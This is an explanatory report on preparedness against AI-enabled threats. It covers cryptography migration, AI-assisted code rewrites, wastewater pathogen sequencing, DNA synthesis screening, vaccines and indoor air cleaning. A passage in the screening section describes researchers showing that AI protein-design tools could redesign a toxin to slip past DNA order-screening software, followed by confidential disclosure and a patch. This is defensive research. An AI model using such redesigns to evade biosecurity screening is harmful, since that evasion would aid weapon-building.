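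The new algorithms may also need replacing one day. In November Anthropic reported a quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation against the actual standards than attacks already known. It recommends continuing the migration, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics where possible, and designing systems so that owners can replace a single scheme quickly. The last recommendation matters most for equipment that will still be running in 2046, because nobody can be confident about which algorithms will last that long.

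### What AI-assisted rewriting can speed up

AI is also making it much cheaper to replace old code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it converted Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer thought the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

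Rust prevents many memory errors, such as a program writing past the end of the space set aside for its data. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70% of the serious vulnerabilities in some of their largest products to memory errors. Rewriting software in Rust could therefore remove thousands of flaws that defenders would otherwise have to find and patch one at a time.

However, these two projects were favourable cases because their owners had the source code, could test the new version automatically on ordinary computers, and could offer it as a download. The maker of a pump controller has to test it with real pumps, including in rare conditions such as a power cut halfway through a start-up. Decades of use have also exposed many of the faults in the controller's old program, while the new one may have faults that nobody has found.

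Suppose that replacing a controller's software takes five years: 12 months of programming, six of testing, six of safety certification and 36 to install it at every customer's site. If AI cuts the programming to one month, the total falls by 18%, to 49 months. Halving the testing as well would bring it to 46 months. AI could save more time by helping owners inventory their existing cryptography, a tedious task that the NSA advises doing first. But installation takes three of the five years in this example, and it depends on shutdowns and site visits. If the controller's public key is fixed in its chip, the owner will need a new controller however quickly somebody can rewrite the software.

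## Detecting an engineered outbreak in time

If health officials notice an outbreak two weeks later, they may face sixteen times as many infected people, whereas the same delay in patching a water utility's controllers doesn't increase the number that are vulnerable. Officials are especially likely to be late if somebody has engineered the pathogen, perhaps with an AI model's help, because most routine tests look only for pathogens on a list.

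### From a sample to an alarm

Biosurveillance, the monitoring of a population for biological threats, starts with samples. Hospitals take them from patients, sewage plants from wastewater, and airports from volunteers and aircraft toilets. Hospital samples come only from people ill enough to seek care. Wastewater also contains pathogens from people who feel fine, which matters for diseases like polio that usually cause no symptoms. When polio resurfaced in New York State in 2022, researchers tested sewage to work out how far it had spread.

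A laboratory then tests the sample, usually with PCR, which copies and counts a short stretch of genetic material chosen in advance. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but it misses any virus that lacks that stretch. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)'s National Wastewater Surveillance System (NWSS) accepted results for 31 targets by the end of 2024. Those tests might still detect a modified version of a listed virus, but they would miss a pathogen unlike anything on the list.

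Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample, in short fragments called reads. Software compares the reads with known genomes and flags anything unexpected. The non-profit SecureBio, whose detection team was formerly called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, also runs software that looks for signs of genetic engineering and uses AI to analyse the flags. But almost all the genetic material in sewage is irrelevant. In the datasets described below, only 2 to 18 reads per million came from viruses that infect humans.

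People still have to confirm a surprising result before anyone raises a public alarm. *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends taking another sample and checking it with a different method, such as PCR. This is possible even for a new virus, because scientists can design a PCR test once sequencing has given them part of its genome.

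Each of these steps takes time. The table uses figures for the American wastewater system in 2023 and 2024, except for the last row, which describes a single false alarm.

| Step | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next sample, at two a week | 1–2 days on average |
| Collecting the sample and testing it | 2–3 days |
| Uploading the result to the national database | 4 days |
| Checking and publishing, after the weekly upload deadline | 2 days |
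| Establishing whether a strange result is real | Several days in one 2025 case |

The median time from collection to upload was seven days, down from 14 in 2022. More than half of that time passed after the laboratory had finished the test. Most health departments were still uploading results by hand, and only ten had automated uploads by the end of 2024.

Untargeted sequencing is slower. SecureBio needs 14 days to get from a sample to a result someone can act on, according to its *Building a three day early warning*. It has a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation and wants to cut this to three days within a year, mostly through faster transport, automated laboratory work and better use of computing. Little of the planned improvement depends on new research, so the delay is mainly a problem of money and organisation.

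Hospitals can be much quicker. The UK government's progress report *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) states that metagenomic sequencing diagnoses severe respiratory infections in an average of seven hours, compared with two to three days for standard tests. But testing starts only after a patient has become seriously ill and reached a participating hospital, which may be more than a week after infection.

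### What a delay costs

Early in an outbreak, the number of infections grows roughly exponentially:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d),

where N0 is the number at the start, t is the time that has passed and d is the doubling time. With a doubling time of 3.5 days, 14 days contain four doublings, so 1,000 infections become 16,000. In three days they become about 1,800. SecureBio's planned improvement would therefore cut the number of people infected by the time of the result almost ninefold. The formula stops working later on, when many people are immune or have started avoiding each other.

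The benefit of faster sequencing depends heavily on how quickly infections double. If they double every 30 days, a 14-day delay increases them by only 38%. Bradshaw explains in *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth* that the Nucleic Acid Observatory's main concern was "stealth" pandemics, which spread without a strong clinical signal. Against a slow stealth pathogen, a two-week turnaround would be tolerable, and whether anyone is sequencing at all matters more. Doctors would probably notice a fast pathogen that quickly made people ill, even without sewage monitoring. The case for three-day sequencing is strongest for a pathogen that spreads fast but goes unnoticed for weeks. This covers fewer scenarios than "the next pandemic", but a capable attacker might aim for such a pathogen.

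### How many people are infected by then

In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated how much sequencing it takes to find a virus in sewage. They compared wastewater data from four earlier studies with estimates of how many local people had each virus at the time. For SARS-CoV-2, they calculated the share of sequencing reads that would come from the virus in a week when 1% of the population became infected. This share ranged from 0.4 reads per billion in one study to 240 per billion in another.

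The model treats a virus as detected once the laboratory has seen a set number of its reads, K. If the laboratory sequences n reads a week, the results imply that the share of people infected by that point is approximately

c = 1% × K / (n × R).

Doubling the sequencing halves c. If processing then takes T days, the share infected when the result arrives is about c × 2^(T/d).

The table gives the estimates for a virus like SARS-CoV-2 at a single site, with K set at 100 reads. The costs are for a year of weekly sequencing.

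| Source of the wastewater data | Weekly reads to detect at 1% infected | Cost to detect at 1% | Cost to detect at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crits-Christoph et al. | 430 million | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Rothman et al. | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Spurbeck et al. | 260 billion | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

The model accounts for how many people were ill, so most of this variation has other causes. Grimm and colleagues point to differences in the sewers, such as how much stormwater dilutes the human waste, and in how laboratories prepare the samples. A better laboratory method might therefore improve sensitivity more than a great deal of extra sequencing. Nobody can be confident about a new site's sensitivity until they have measured it.

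Suppose a site sequences a billion reads a week and infections double every 3.5 days. Using the Crits-Christoph figures, the virus becomes detectable when 0.43% of people have been infected. If results take 14 days, about 7% have been infected by the time they arrive, compared with 0.8% if results take three days. Using the Rothman figures, the same calculation gives 27% and 3%, though growth would have begun to slow before infections reached 27%. Using the Spurbeck figures, the site would not detect the virus however many people caught it.

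At this doubling time, saving 11 days has about the same effect as sequencing nine times as much, so it makes sense for SecureBio to work on speed. Its laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week but has been processing far fewer because of the price of sequencing supplies.

Other viruses can be easier or harder to detect. Norovirus, which infects the gut and reaches the sewers in large amounts, would cost only $52,200 to $141,000 a year to detect at 1%. Influenza was so rare in the untargeted data that, in most cases, the researchers could set only an upper limit on its share of the reads. An engineered respiratory virus could be just as hard to detect.

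Laboratories can detect known viruses much more cheaply by adding molecular probes that pull matching genetic material out of the sample before sequencing. In two of the studies, this lowered the yearly cost of detecting SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01% to $69,100 and $287,000. But the probes have to match the virus, and using them may make other viruses harder to find. A health department on a tight budget would have good reason to buy the probes, but it would then be less prepared for a previously unknown pathogen.

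### Sampling enough people

All these estimates apply only to populations whose sewage is sampled. If an outbreak starts elsewhere, sampling can't detect it until it reaches a monitored city.

Hospital sequencing shows how low coverage can delay detection. Suppose one infected person in 100 becomes severely ill, ten days after infection. When the first severe patient arrives, about 700 people have been infected, again assuming a 3.5-day doubling time. If hospitals sequence only one severe patient in 20, the first one they sequence will on average be the twentieth, by which time about 14,500 people have been infected. In this example, low coverage delays detection by 15 days, far more than the time saved by diagnosing a patient in seven hours instead of three days.

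If hospitals had a sample from every severely ill patient sequenced, they might notice a fast and severe disease as early as a sensitive wastewater system would, but they would be bad at detecting a stealth pathogen. A country that wants protection from both needs to sample hospital patients and wastewater.

### What is running in 2026

The United States built its targeted wastewater system quickly. The National Wastewater Surveillance System (NWSS) grew from 295 sites covering about 12% of the population in 2020 to 1,967 sites covering about 45% in 2023. It can also add tests for a known virus quickly. The number of sites testing for H5 bird flu rose from 25 in 2023 to 551 in 2024, after the virus began spreading among dairy cattle. If sequencing anywhere revealed a new pathogen, the system could probably start testing for it within months.

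The wastewater testing network has since shrunk from 1,871 sites in 2024 to about 1,300 in June 2026, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026). The CDC's 2024 figure includes sites that reported for only part of the year, which may explain some of the difference. The remaining sites cover 144 million people, or a little over 40% of the population, so most of the lost sites were probably small. Coverage is very uneven, with 80 sites in California and fewer than five each in Louisiana and Mississippi.

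Untargeted sequencing has spread much more slowly, although researchers showed years ago that it could work. In the Crits-Christoph study, published in February 2021, 71% of samples contained SARS-CoV-2 reads even without probes. The Nucleic Acid Observatory published its first sensitivity estimates in August 2023, according to SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*.

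The largest public dataset comes from CASPER, a network that includes SecureBio and several university laboratories. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples collected between December 2023 and December 2025 from 27 sites in nine states. The sites cover 13 million people, about 4% of the US population. CASPER's results rose and fell with PCR tests and clinical data for COVID-19, influenza A and another common respiratory virus, which is good evidence that the method works for familiar diseases.

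Almost five years after the Crits-Christoph study, untargeted sequencing reached about 4% of Americans, whereas targeted testing had reached 45% within about three years of the system's launch. Both use sewage from the same kinds of treatment plant, so difficulty collecting samples is unlikely to explain the gap. Targeted testing was a response to an emergency and received several hundred million dollars of federal money.

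The CDC's traveller programme also collects samples that could help find new pathogens. Since 2021, more than a million arriving passengers have volunteered, and the CDC has analysed over 2,600 samples of aircraft wastewater, according to CDC (2026). The programme published the first two detections of a new influenza variant, H3N2 subclade K, seven days before the next public sequence. In an outbreak that doubles every 3.5 days, there are a quarter as many infections a week earlier. However, seven days is the gap between publications, and another laboratory may have found the variant earlier without publishing it.

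Britain has chosen almost the opposite mix, with untargeted sequencing in hospitals and targeted tests in sewers. By July 2026, 18 NHS sites were setting up or running respiratory metagenomics, towards a goal of 30. Eight large hospitals were sending results to mSCAPE, a national platform that UKHSA, the country's health security agency, launched in January 2025. The platform received about 900 samples between October 2025 and March 2026, or roughly 35 a week for a country of nearly 70 million people. British wastewater testing covered 31 sites and 12 priority pathogens. The government plans to expand it and to try sampling the air in crowded places.

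Many other programmes also rely on lists of diseases to test for. The Australian Centre for Disease Control's *National Wastewater Surveillance Program* (2026) tests selected sites for priority diseases such as COVID-19 and influenza. The Gansu researchers used untargeted sequencing between 2024 and 2026, but for a study in one province rather than a national warning system.

### Paying for it

The American wastewater surveillance system has lacked secure funding for most of 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026), Congress paid for it with more than $500 million of COVID-19 relief between 2021 and 2024 but had not given it a permanent budget. *Tell Congress to Fully Fund CDC's National Wastewater Surveillance Program*, an appeal by the campaign group People's CDC, objected to a White House proposal to cut the 2026 budget from $125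 million to $25 million.

Reports then conflicted about the national programme's funding. In February, after Congress passed a budget for the year, the trade publication Water Online reported that funding appeared secure. But in April a group of health organisations, including the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), asked Congress for at least $120 million for 2027 and warned that the CDC would have no money for the programme after 30 September. In May a CDC official told the Washington Examiner that unspent pandemic money was keeping the programme running.

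The CDC was still publishing new wastewater results every Friday in early November. Many states had planned for a funding gap by stretching earlier grants, in most cases into 2027 and in Ohio until July 2029. The Sumter Item's *U.S. measles outbreak prompts bipartisan call for more wastewater testing* (2026) reports that at the start of December, days after the country lost its measles elimination status, a bipartisan group in Congress was backing a bill to strengthen the testing system. Still, a laboratory without assured funding for next autumn is unlikely to buy expensive sequencing equipment or hire specialists to run it.

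The current surveillance system mostly cannot detect a new pathogen. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, a report for the think tank IFP, Grimm argues that large-scale sequencing needs many samples and sustained funding. The government already collects suitable samples through the National Wastewater Surveillance System (NWSS), the traveller programme and a scheme for studying unexplained clinical samples. SecureBio considers its own grant enough to demonstrate fast detection, but says that robust protection for a whole country would take significantly more money.

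In the two more favourable studies above, detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01% costs between $2 million and $8 million a year per site. Covering twenty large cities would therefore cost between $40 million and $160 million a year, before any savings from cheaper sequencing. That is about what the health organisations want for the existing system, an amount Congress has struggled to commit to.

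The request is harder to justify because performance is uncertain. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* notes that decision-makers lack evidence on the cost and performance of different designs. A city with sewers like those in the Spurbeck study could spend millions and detect very little.

### Does anyone act on the alarm?

One objection to this spending is that governments often wait even when they have a warning. The World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and declared an international emergency 30 days later. Britain announced its first two COVID-19 cases on 31 January 2020, and the government ordered a national lockdown 52 days later, on 23 March. Saving 11 days in a laboratory can look trivial next to these delays.

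But delays add up, and while infections grow exponentially, a day saved at any stage reduces them by the same proportion. If a government always takes 52 days to act after an alarm, an alarm that comes 11 days earlier lets it act 11 days earlier, when about a ninth as many people are infected. The objection is right about a government that waits for hospitals to fill up, because an earlier alarm would not change when it acts.

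Britain in early 2020 was probably somewhere between the two. The government knew about the virus, but there was too little testing to show how far it had spread. Wastewater data might have helped show this, but ministers would still have had to believe the data.

Hesitation is also reasonable because the alarm may be false. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes how, in 2025, a contractor sequencing American wastewater found fragments of SARS-CoV-2 alongside apparently synthetic material and reported that it could not rule out something malicious. The report, full of jargon and unlabelled diagrams, reached senior health officials just before a holiday weekend. Experts took several days to establish that the material was laboratory contamination. In a real outbreak doubling every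 3.5 days, the number of infections would have more than doubled during four days of checking.

In 2024, wastewater monitoring suddenly detected H5 bird flu at several sites, and health departments launched expensive investigations. The virus had come from milk processing and from washing farm vehicles, not from infected people. The PCR results were right that the virus was present but couldn't identify its source, so they were not enough to guide a decision.

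False alarms also make officials less willing to respond to later alarms. The Center for Health Security cites BioWatch, a long-running US programme for detecting airborne biological attacks, which lost the trust of state and local partners because of its false positives. Even a very accurate sequencing system would have this problem. If it processed 80 samples a week and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise about four false alarms a year. If a real attack came once in 20 years, officials would investigate about 80 false alarms for each real one. They could reasonably refuse to close schools because of a single flag.

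Officials could still take smaller steps straight away, such as collecting more samples, sending the sequence to experts or asking hospitals to look out for unusual cases. The Center for Health Security wants officials to agree in advance on levels of concern, what to do at each level and who has the authority to do it. It gives the example of PulseNet, a network that tracks food poisoning, which introduced genome sequencing in stages, along with shared methods and trained staff in the states. By one estimate, PulseNet prevents about 270,000 illnesses a year. Its investigators get regular practice from real cases of food poisoning, whereas practice for engineered pandemics will have to come from exercises.

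Agreeing on such rules would probably cost far less than sequencing the sewage of twenty cities and would require no new technology. As of May 2026, however, American health officials still had no standard procedure for deciding whether to worry about a strange sequence or what to do next.

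## DNA screening, vaccines and clean indoor air: from proven to installed

Officials who believe an alarm still need a way to protect people. Nobody can make a vaccine against a new virus until it has been identified, so vaccines are largely made in response to a threat. Air filters remove particles of any virus, so schools can install them years before an outbreak. Companies that manufacture DNA can also act in advance by refusing to sell an attacker the material for a virus, but only if their software is set up to detect it.

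### Checking orders and customers

In 2002 microbiologists built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA, using the virus's published sequence. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), this cost $300,000 then, and the same genetic material costs less than $1,000 today. Laboratories now order custom DNA online and receive it within days.

A DNA synthesis company that screens its orders checks both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the requested DNA, and the protein it would produce, with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Vaccine researchers need some of the same material, so a match doesn't prove bad intent. Staff therefore look at the customer's publications and institutional affiliations for a plausible reason for the order, and check the customer against sanctions lists.

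Free software makes the sequence check cheap. The customer check costs about $14 when a person does it, or 7–20% of the price of a typical gene-length order. A company doesn't have to repeat the full check for every order from a regular customer. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of a customer check to $1.18 with no loss of accuracy.

Agreeing on what counts as dangerous is harder. Government lists mostly name organisms and toxins rather than DNA sequences, as Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* explains, so companies have screened against different databases. An industry-backed consortium has now sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, but no government has issued a detailed enough standard.

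### Who screens

DNA screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes its American history as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, dates from 2010 and has more than 40 members in ten countries. IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that sell gene-length DNA, so the consortium includes at most about a fifth of them. Its members include some of the largest sellers, and some companies outside the group also screen.

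The other DNA synthesis companies have little commercial reason to join in screening. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, and if screening prevented one, everybody would benefit while the company paid the cost. The guide describes ordering a short fragment of the Ebola genome, which arrived at a shared office without any questions being asked.

IFP wants more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030. It bases this target partly on a model in which patchy screening achieves almost nothing and the benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50–60%. A simplified version shows why. Suppose an attacker can't tell which companies screen and keeps ordering until they succeed or the police stop them. Let c be the share of companies that screen, e the share of dangerous orders that screening catches, and s the chance that a caught order leads to the attacker's arrest. The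 attacker eventually succeeds with probability

(1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − s)).

With e at 90% and s at 50%, raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the attacker's chance of success only from 95% to 90%. The chance falls to 44% at 80% coverage and 18% at full coverage. If companies refuse suspicious orders but never report them, s is zero and a persistent attacker always succeeds eventually, whatever the coverage. These inputs are invented, and IFP's own are partly guesswork because there are no real attacks to calibrate them against. But the model is still a good argument for mandatory reporting, which gets less attention than screening software.

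### The American rules

The US government first tied research funding to screening in April 2024, with a framework that let suppliers attest to their own compliance. In May 2025 an executive order told agencies to revise or replace it. The official web page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, then carried a notice that a new version was coming. The old framework was due to change its screening rules on 13 October 2026, according to a guide for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). That date passed without a replacement.

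According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. NIST will set the standards and test the screening systems. Suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

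This is much stronger than self-certification, but it will not be in full force until October 2027, 25 years after the poliovirus experiment and three and a half years after the first framework. It may take even longer. Drew Endy of Stanford University warned that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

The policy also leaves out privately funded laboratories and companies. A supplier that serves both federal grantees and private buyers may find it easier to screen every customer, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to screen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules cover only new benchtop machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange those already in laboratories but does not require it, so an old machine may stay in use for as long as it works.

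Compliance and deterrence also conflict. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, which researchers need to follow the rules. IFP had argued against public lists because deterrence works best when an attacker cannot tell which suppliers screen. A law that covered every supplier would remove most of this problem.

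Congress has bills that would require DNA synthesis screening. One of them, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would make it mandatory for every company selling to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June, DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). NTI hopes Congress will act early in 2027 and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. On that schedule, binding rules for the whole market would arrive in 2028 at the earliest.

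### Rules elsewhere

| Place | Share of gene-length DNA providers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 33% | Leading companies screen voluntarily |
| United States | 25% | Mandatory for federally funded buyers, in full force from October 2027 |
| European Union | 11% | Mandatory screening proposed in the Biotech Act |
| United Kingdom | Not given separately | Mandatory screening is a government priority |

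The EU's proposal is part of a much larger bill, so disputes unrelated to security can delay it. Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) reported that ministers were divided in June over how long drug companies should keep their monopolies. In Britain, IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, for a net benefit of £150 million a year, which implies a cost of about £60 million a year. The estimate depends heavily on how likely a pandemic from synthetic DNA is, which nobody knows.

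American and European mandates would together cover only 36% of providers, and adding China would bring the total to 69%. Reaching 80% therefore depends on other countries, voluntary screening, or rules that apply to foreign sellers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the American market could spread screening faster than diplomacy could. In at least one case, a German provider adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to stay eligible for US research grants.

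### A gap in the software

Screening software also needs updates. In October 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found that openly available AI tools could redesign a well-known toxin so that the software used by two large DNA companies did not recognise it. The software checked for similarity to known natural sequences, but the redesigns changed the protein's sequence and were meant to keep its shape, which largely determines what a protein does.

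The researchers told the companies and a few government contacts in confidence. Wittmann recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening platforms had a fix within one or two weeks. The team then spent months testing the fix on tens of thousands of redesigned versions of 72 proteins, to check that it worked for more than one toxin. Around July 2024 they gave details of the problem and the improved software to the industry consortium's members. The peer-reviewed paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in October 2025, nearly two years after the discovery. Deciding how much could safely be published took much of that time.

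Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in the earlier preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, that the updated tools detected on average 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. That likelihood was based on computer predictions, so the 3% that the tools missed were not necessarily dangerous. In later laboratory tests on harmless proteins, a few similar redesigns did not reliably keep their function.

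This patch was deployed faster than most software patches. The whole consortium received notice roughly nine months after the discovery, and the main screening platforms had protection long before the notice. It helped that a few suppliers provide the software and that the researchers found the problem before any known attacker did. But the patch doesn't help a company that doesn't screen, which is why IFP argued in June that screening coverage was more urgent than resistance to AI-designed sequences.

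That ranking may not hold for long. IFP's guide came from staff at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. In November, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote in Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate without further patches, and that other technical advances mean screening gene-length orders alone is no longer enough. James Diggans, who chairs the industry consortium, has suggested repeating the Microsoft exercise every six months, which would keep up with AI better than a government policy that must be reviewed only every four years.

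### Vaccines in 100 days

If an attacker gets past these checks, or starts from a natural virus, a vaccine may eventually end the outbreak. Chinese scientists published the genome of SARS-CoV-2 on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days later. The 100 Days Mission, which Britain launched during its G7 presidency in 2021, aims to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready for use within 100 days of the world recognising a pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine fund, leads much of the mission's vaccine work.

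Designing a vaccine faster would save very little time. Moderna settled on the sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the genome was published, and the first volunteer received a dose on day 65. The United States authorised the vaccine on day 342, so about four fifths of the time came after the first dose, while Moderna tested the vaccine in tens of thousands of people and built up production.

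The mission therefore tries to do more of the work before an outbreak. Researchers would develop and test prototype vaccines for each of the roughly 25 families of viruses that infect people, so that a new vaccine would need only a small change to a familiar product. Trial sites would already have approved protocols and trained staff, and factories would be ready to switch products. Regulators would assess data as it arrived and might first authorise the vaccine only for people at high risk. A virus engineered to look unlike its relatives could undo some of this preparation.

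The US government has cut some of the funding this depends on. In August 2025 its health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used against COVID-19. It had already cancelled its support for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, including an award of about $590 million made that January. In December CEPI agreed to provide up to $54.3 million for a late-stage trial of the bird flu vaccine. This may save that vaccine, but it is a small fraction of what the US government withdrew.

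Even if the mission succeeds, 100 days is a long time in an outbreak. If infections double every seven days, they double about 14 times in 100 days, so 100 infections would grow roughly 20,000-fold, to two million. If measures available on the first day stretched the doubling time to 14 days, the same 100 infections would grow about 140-fold, to 14,000. People would start to stay at home long before day 100, but that is costly too.

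After a vaccine is authorised, factories still have to produce billions of doses and health workers have to deliver them. IFP notes that even in the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, the fastest in history, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. The number of people a vaccine can still help therefore depends largely on measures that slow the outbreak in its first months.

### Cleaning the air

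Filters and ultraviolet light can work from the first day of an outbreak because they act on features that almost all airborne pathogens share. A filter traps particles by their physical properties, and ultraviolet light damages the genetic material or proteins that a virus needs to infect people. Neither requires a sample, a genome or a list of threats. Engineering a virus to evade vaccines would not make it better at passing through a filter. These defences do much less against diseases that spread by touch, food or insects, or between people standing close together.

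In 2023 ASHRAE, the main professional body for ventilation engineers, published a standard for how much clean air a room needs to limit infection. A classroom needs about 40 cubic feet a minute per person, counting filtered or disinfected air as well as outside air, so 25 people would need 1,000. If the ventilation supplies 375, portable filters have to provide the other 625. One or two home-made units, made from a household fan attached to several furnace filters, could supply that for perhaps $200 in materials, plus the cost of electricity and replacement filters. They are noisy, and a teacher may well turn them off.

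In a well-mixed room, the concentration of virus is inversely proportional to the supply of clean air, so this would cut the concentration by about 62%. Suppose that in an outbreak each infected person infects two others every seven days, half of all infections happen in rooms like this one, and a person's risk is proportional to the amount of virus in the air. If every such room met the standard, each person would infect about 1.4 others. Over 100 days the outbreak would grow 95-fold instead of 20,000-fold. If only one room in ten met the standard, it would still grow almost 13,000-fold.

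This is a very favourable example, but it shows that a defence that looks mediocre in one room can matter a lot when nearly every room has it. We are still far from that level of coverage. ASHRAE's standard is voluntary unless a building code or an owner adopts it. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 41% of school districts needed to update or replace heating and ventilation systems in at least half of their schools. Pandemic relief money has since paid for some improvements.

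Far-ultraviolet light could clean air faster and more quietly. Older germicidal lamps can injure eyes and skin, so installers have to keep their light away from people. Far-ultraviolet lamps, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, seem much safer because the outermost layers of the skin and eyes absorb most of their light. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (2022), Eadie and colleagues continuously sprayed bacteria into a chamber whose ventilation replaced the air three times an hour. Five lamps reduced the live bacteria in the air by 98.4%, which would otherwise have taken more than 180 additional air changes an hour.

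It is much less clear how many infections ultraviolet light prevents in ordinary buildings. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet light in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. The rate of respiratory infections was about 9% lower with the lamps, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Residents also met staff and each other in places the lamps did not cover, so the trial is better evidence about partial installation than about treating a whole building. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that a 98% reduction in a test chamber means 98% fewer infections.

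Safety rules are also unsettled. At 222 nanometres, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists sets an eye exposure limit about seven times that of the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection. A building that follows the stricter limit has to use fewer or weaker lamps. The lamps also produce some ozone, which matters most in poorly ventilated rooms. Fixtures typically cost hundreds of dollars or more, so an owner could reasonably start with filters.

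### Masks in a warehouse

Respirators such as the N95 are close-fitting masks that filter at least 95% of test particles. US workplace rules assume that a properly fitted one reduces exposure tenfold. Trials among health workers mostly have not shown a clear advantage over surgical masks, perhaps because people take respirators off or catch infections outside work. People might wear them more carefully in a severe pandemic, but the trials are a reason not to rely on the tenfold figure.

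In March 2020 US officials estimated that the country would need 3.5 billion N95 respirators for a severe pandemic year and had about 1% of that in its national stockpile. The government had handed out some 85 million during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced most of them. Disposable respirators also expire. If they last five years and cost $1 each, maintaining a stockpile of 3.5 billion would cost about $700 million a year, not counting storage.

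Reusable respirators, which have a rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters, could be much cheaper over time. Buying one for each of 20 million essential workers would cost $600 million once, assuming a price of $30, plus a smaller amount for new filters. Handing them out in advance would also save time. A nurse who already has a respirator that fits can wear it on the day of the alarm, while a mask in a federal warehouse still has to reach her hospital and be checked for fit.

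## Why institutions adopt protection late, and what has made them faster

Equifax, one of the largest American credit-reporting companies, knew that it was bad at patching well before its 2017 breach. An internal audit had found eight weaknesses in its patching and recommended automated patching and a full inventory of machines, but Equifax had neither in place in time (Murphy and Stone, 2025, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*). In March 2017 the US government warned the company about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications. Staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and took records on about 148 million Americans.

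Equifax had a security team, regular audits and a direct warning, so ignorance and poverty don't explain the delay.

### Paying now for something that may never happen

Whoever installs a defence pays for all of it and usually gets only part of the benefit. Equifax's settlement came to at least $380 million, which is less than $3 for each person whose records it lost. Attackers stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025, and Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that this cost the country £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. Many of these were suppliers and dealers, who could do nothing about the carmaker's security. Like Equifax, DNA companies that pay for screening mostly protect people who aren't their customers.

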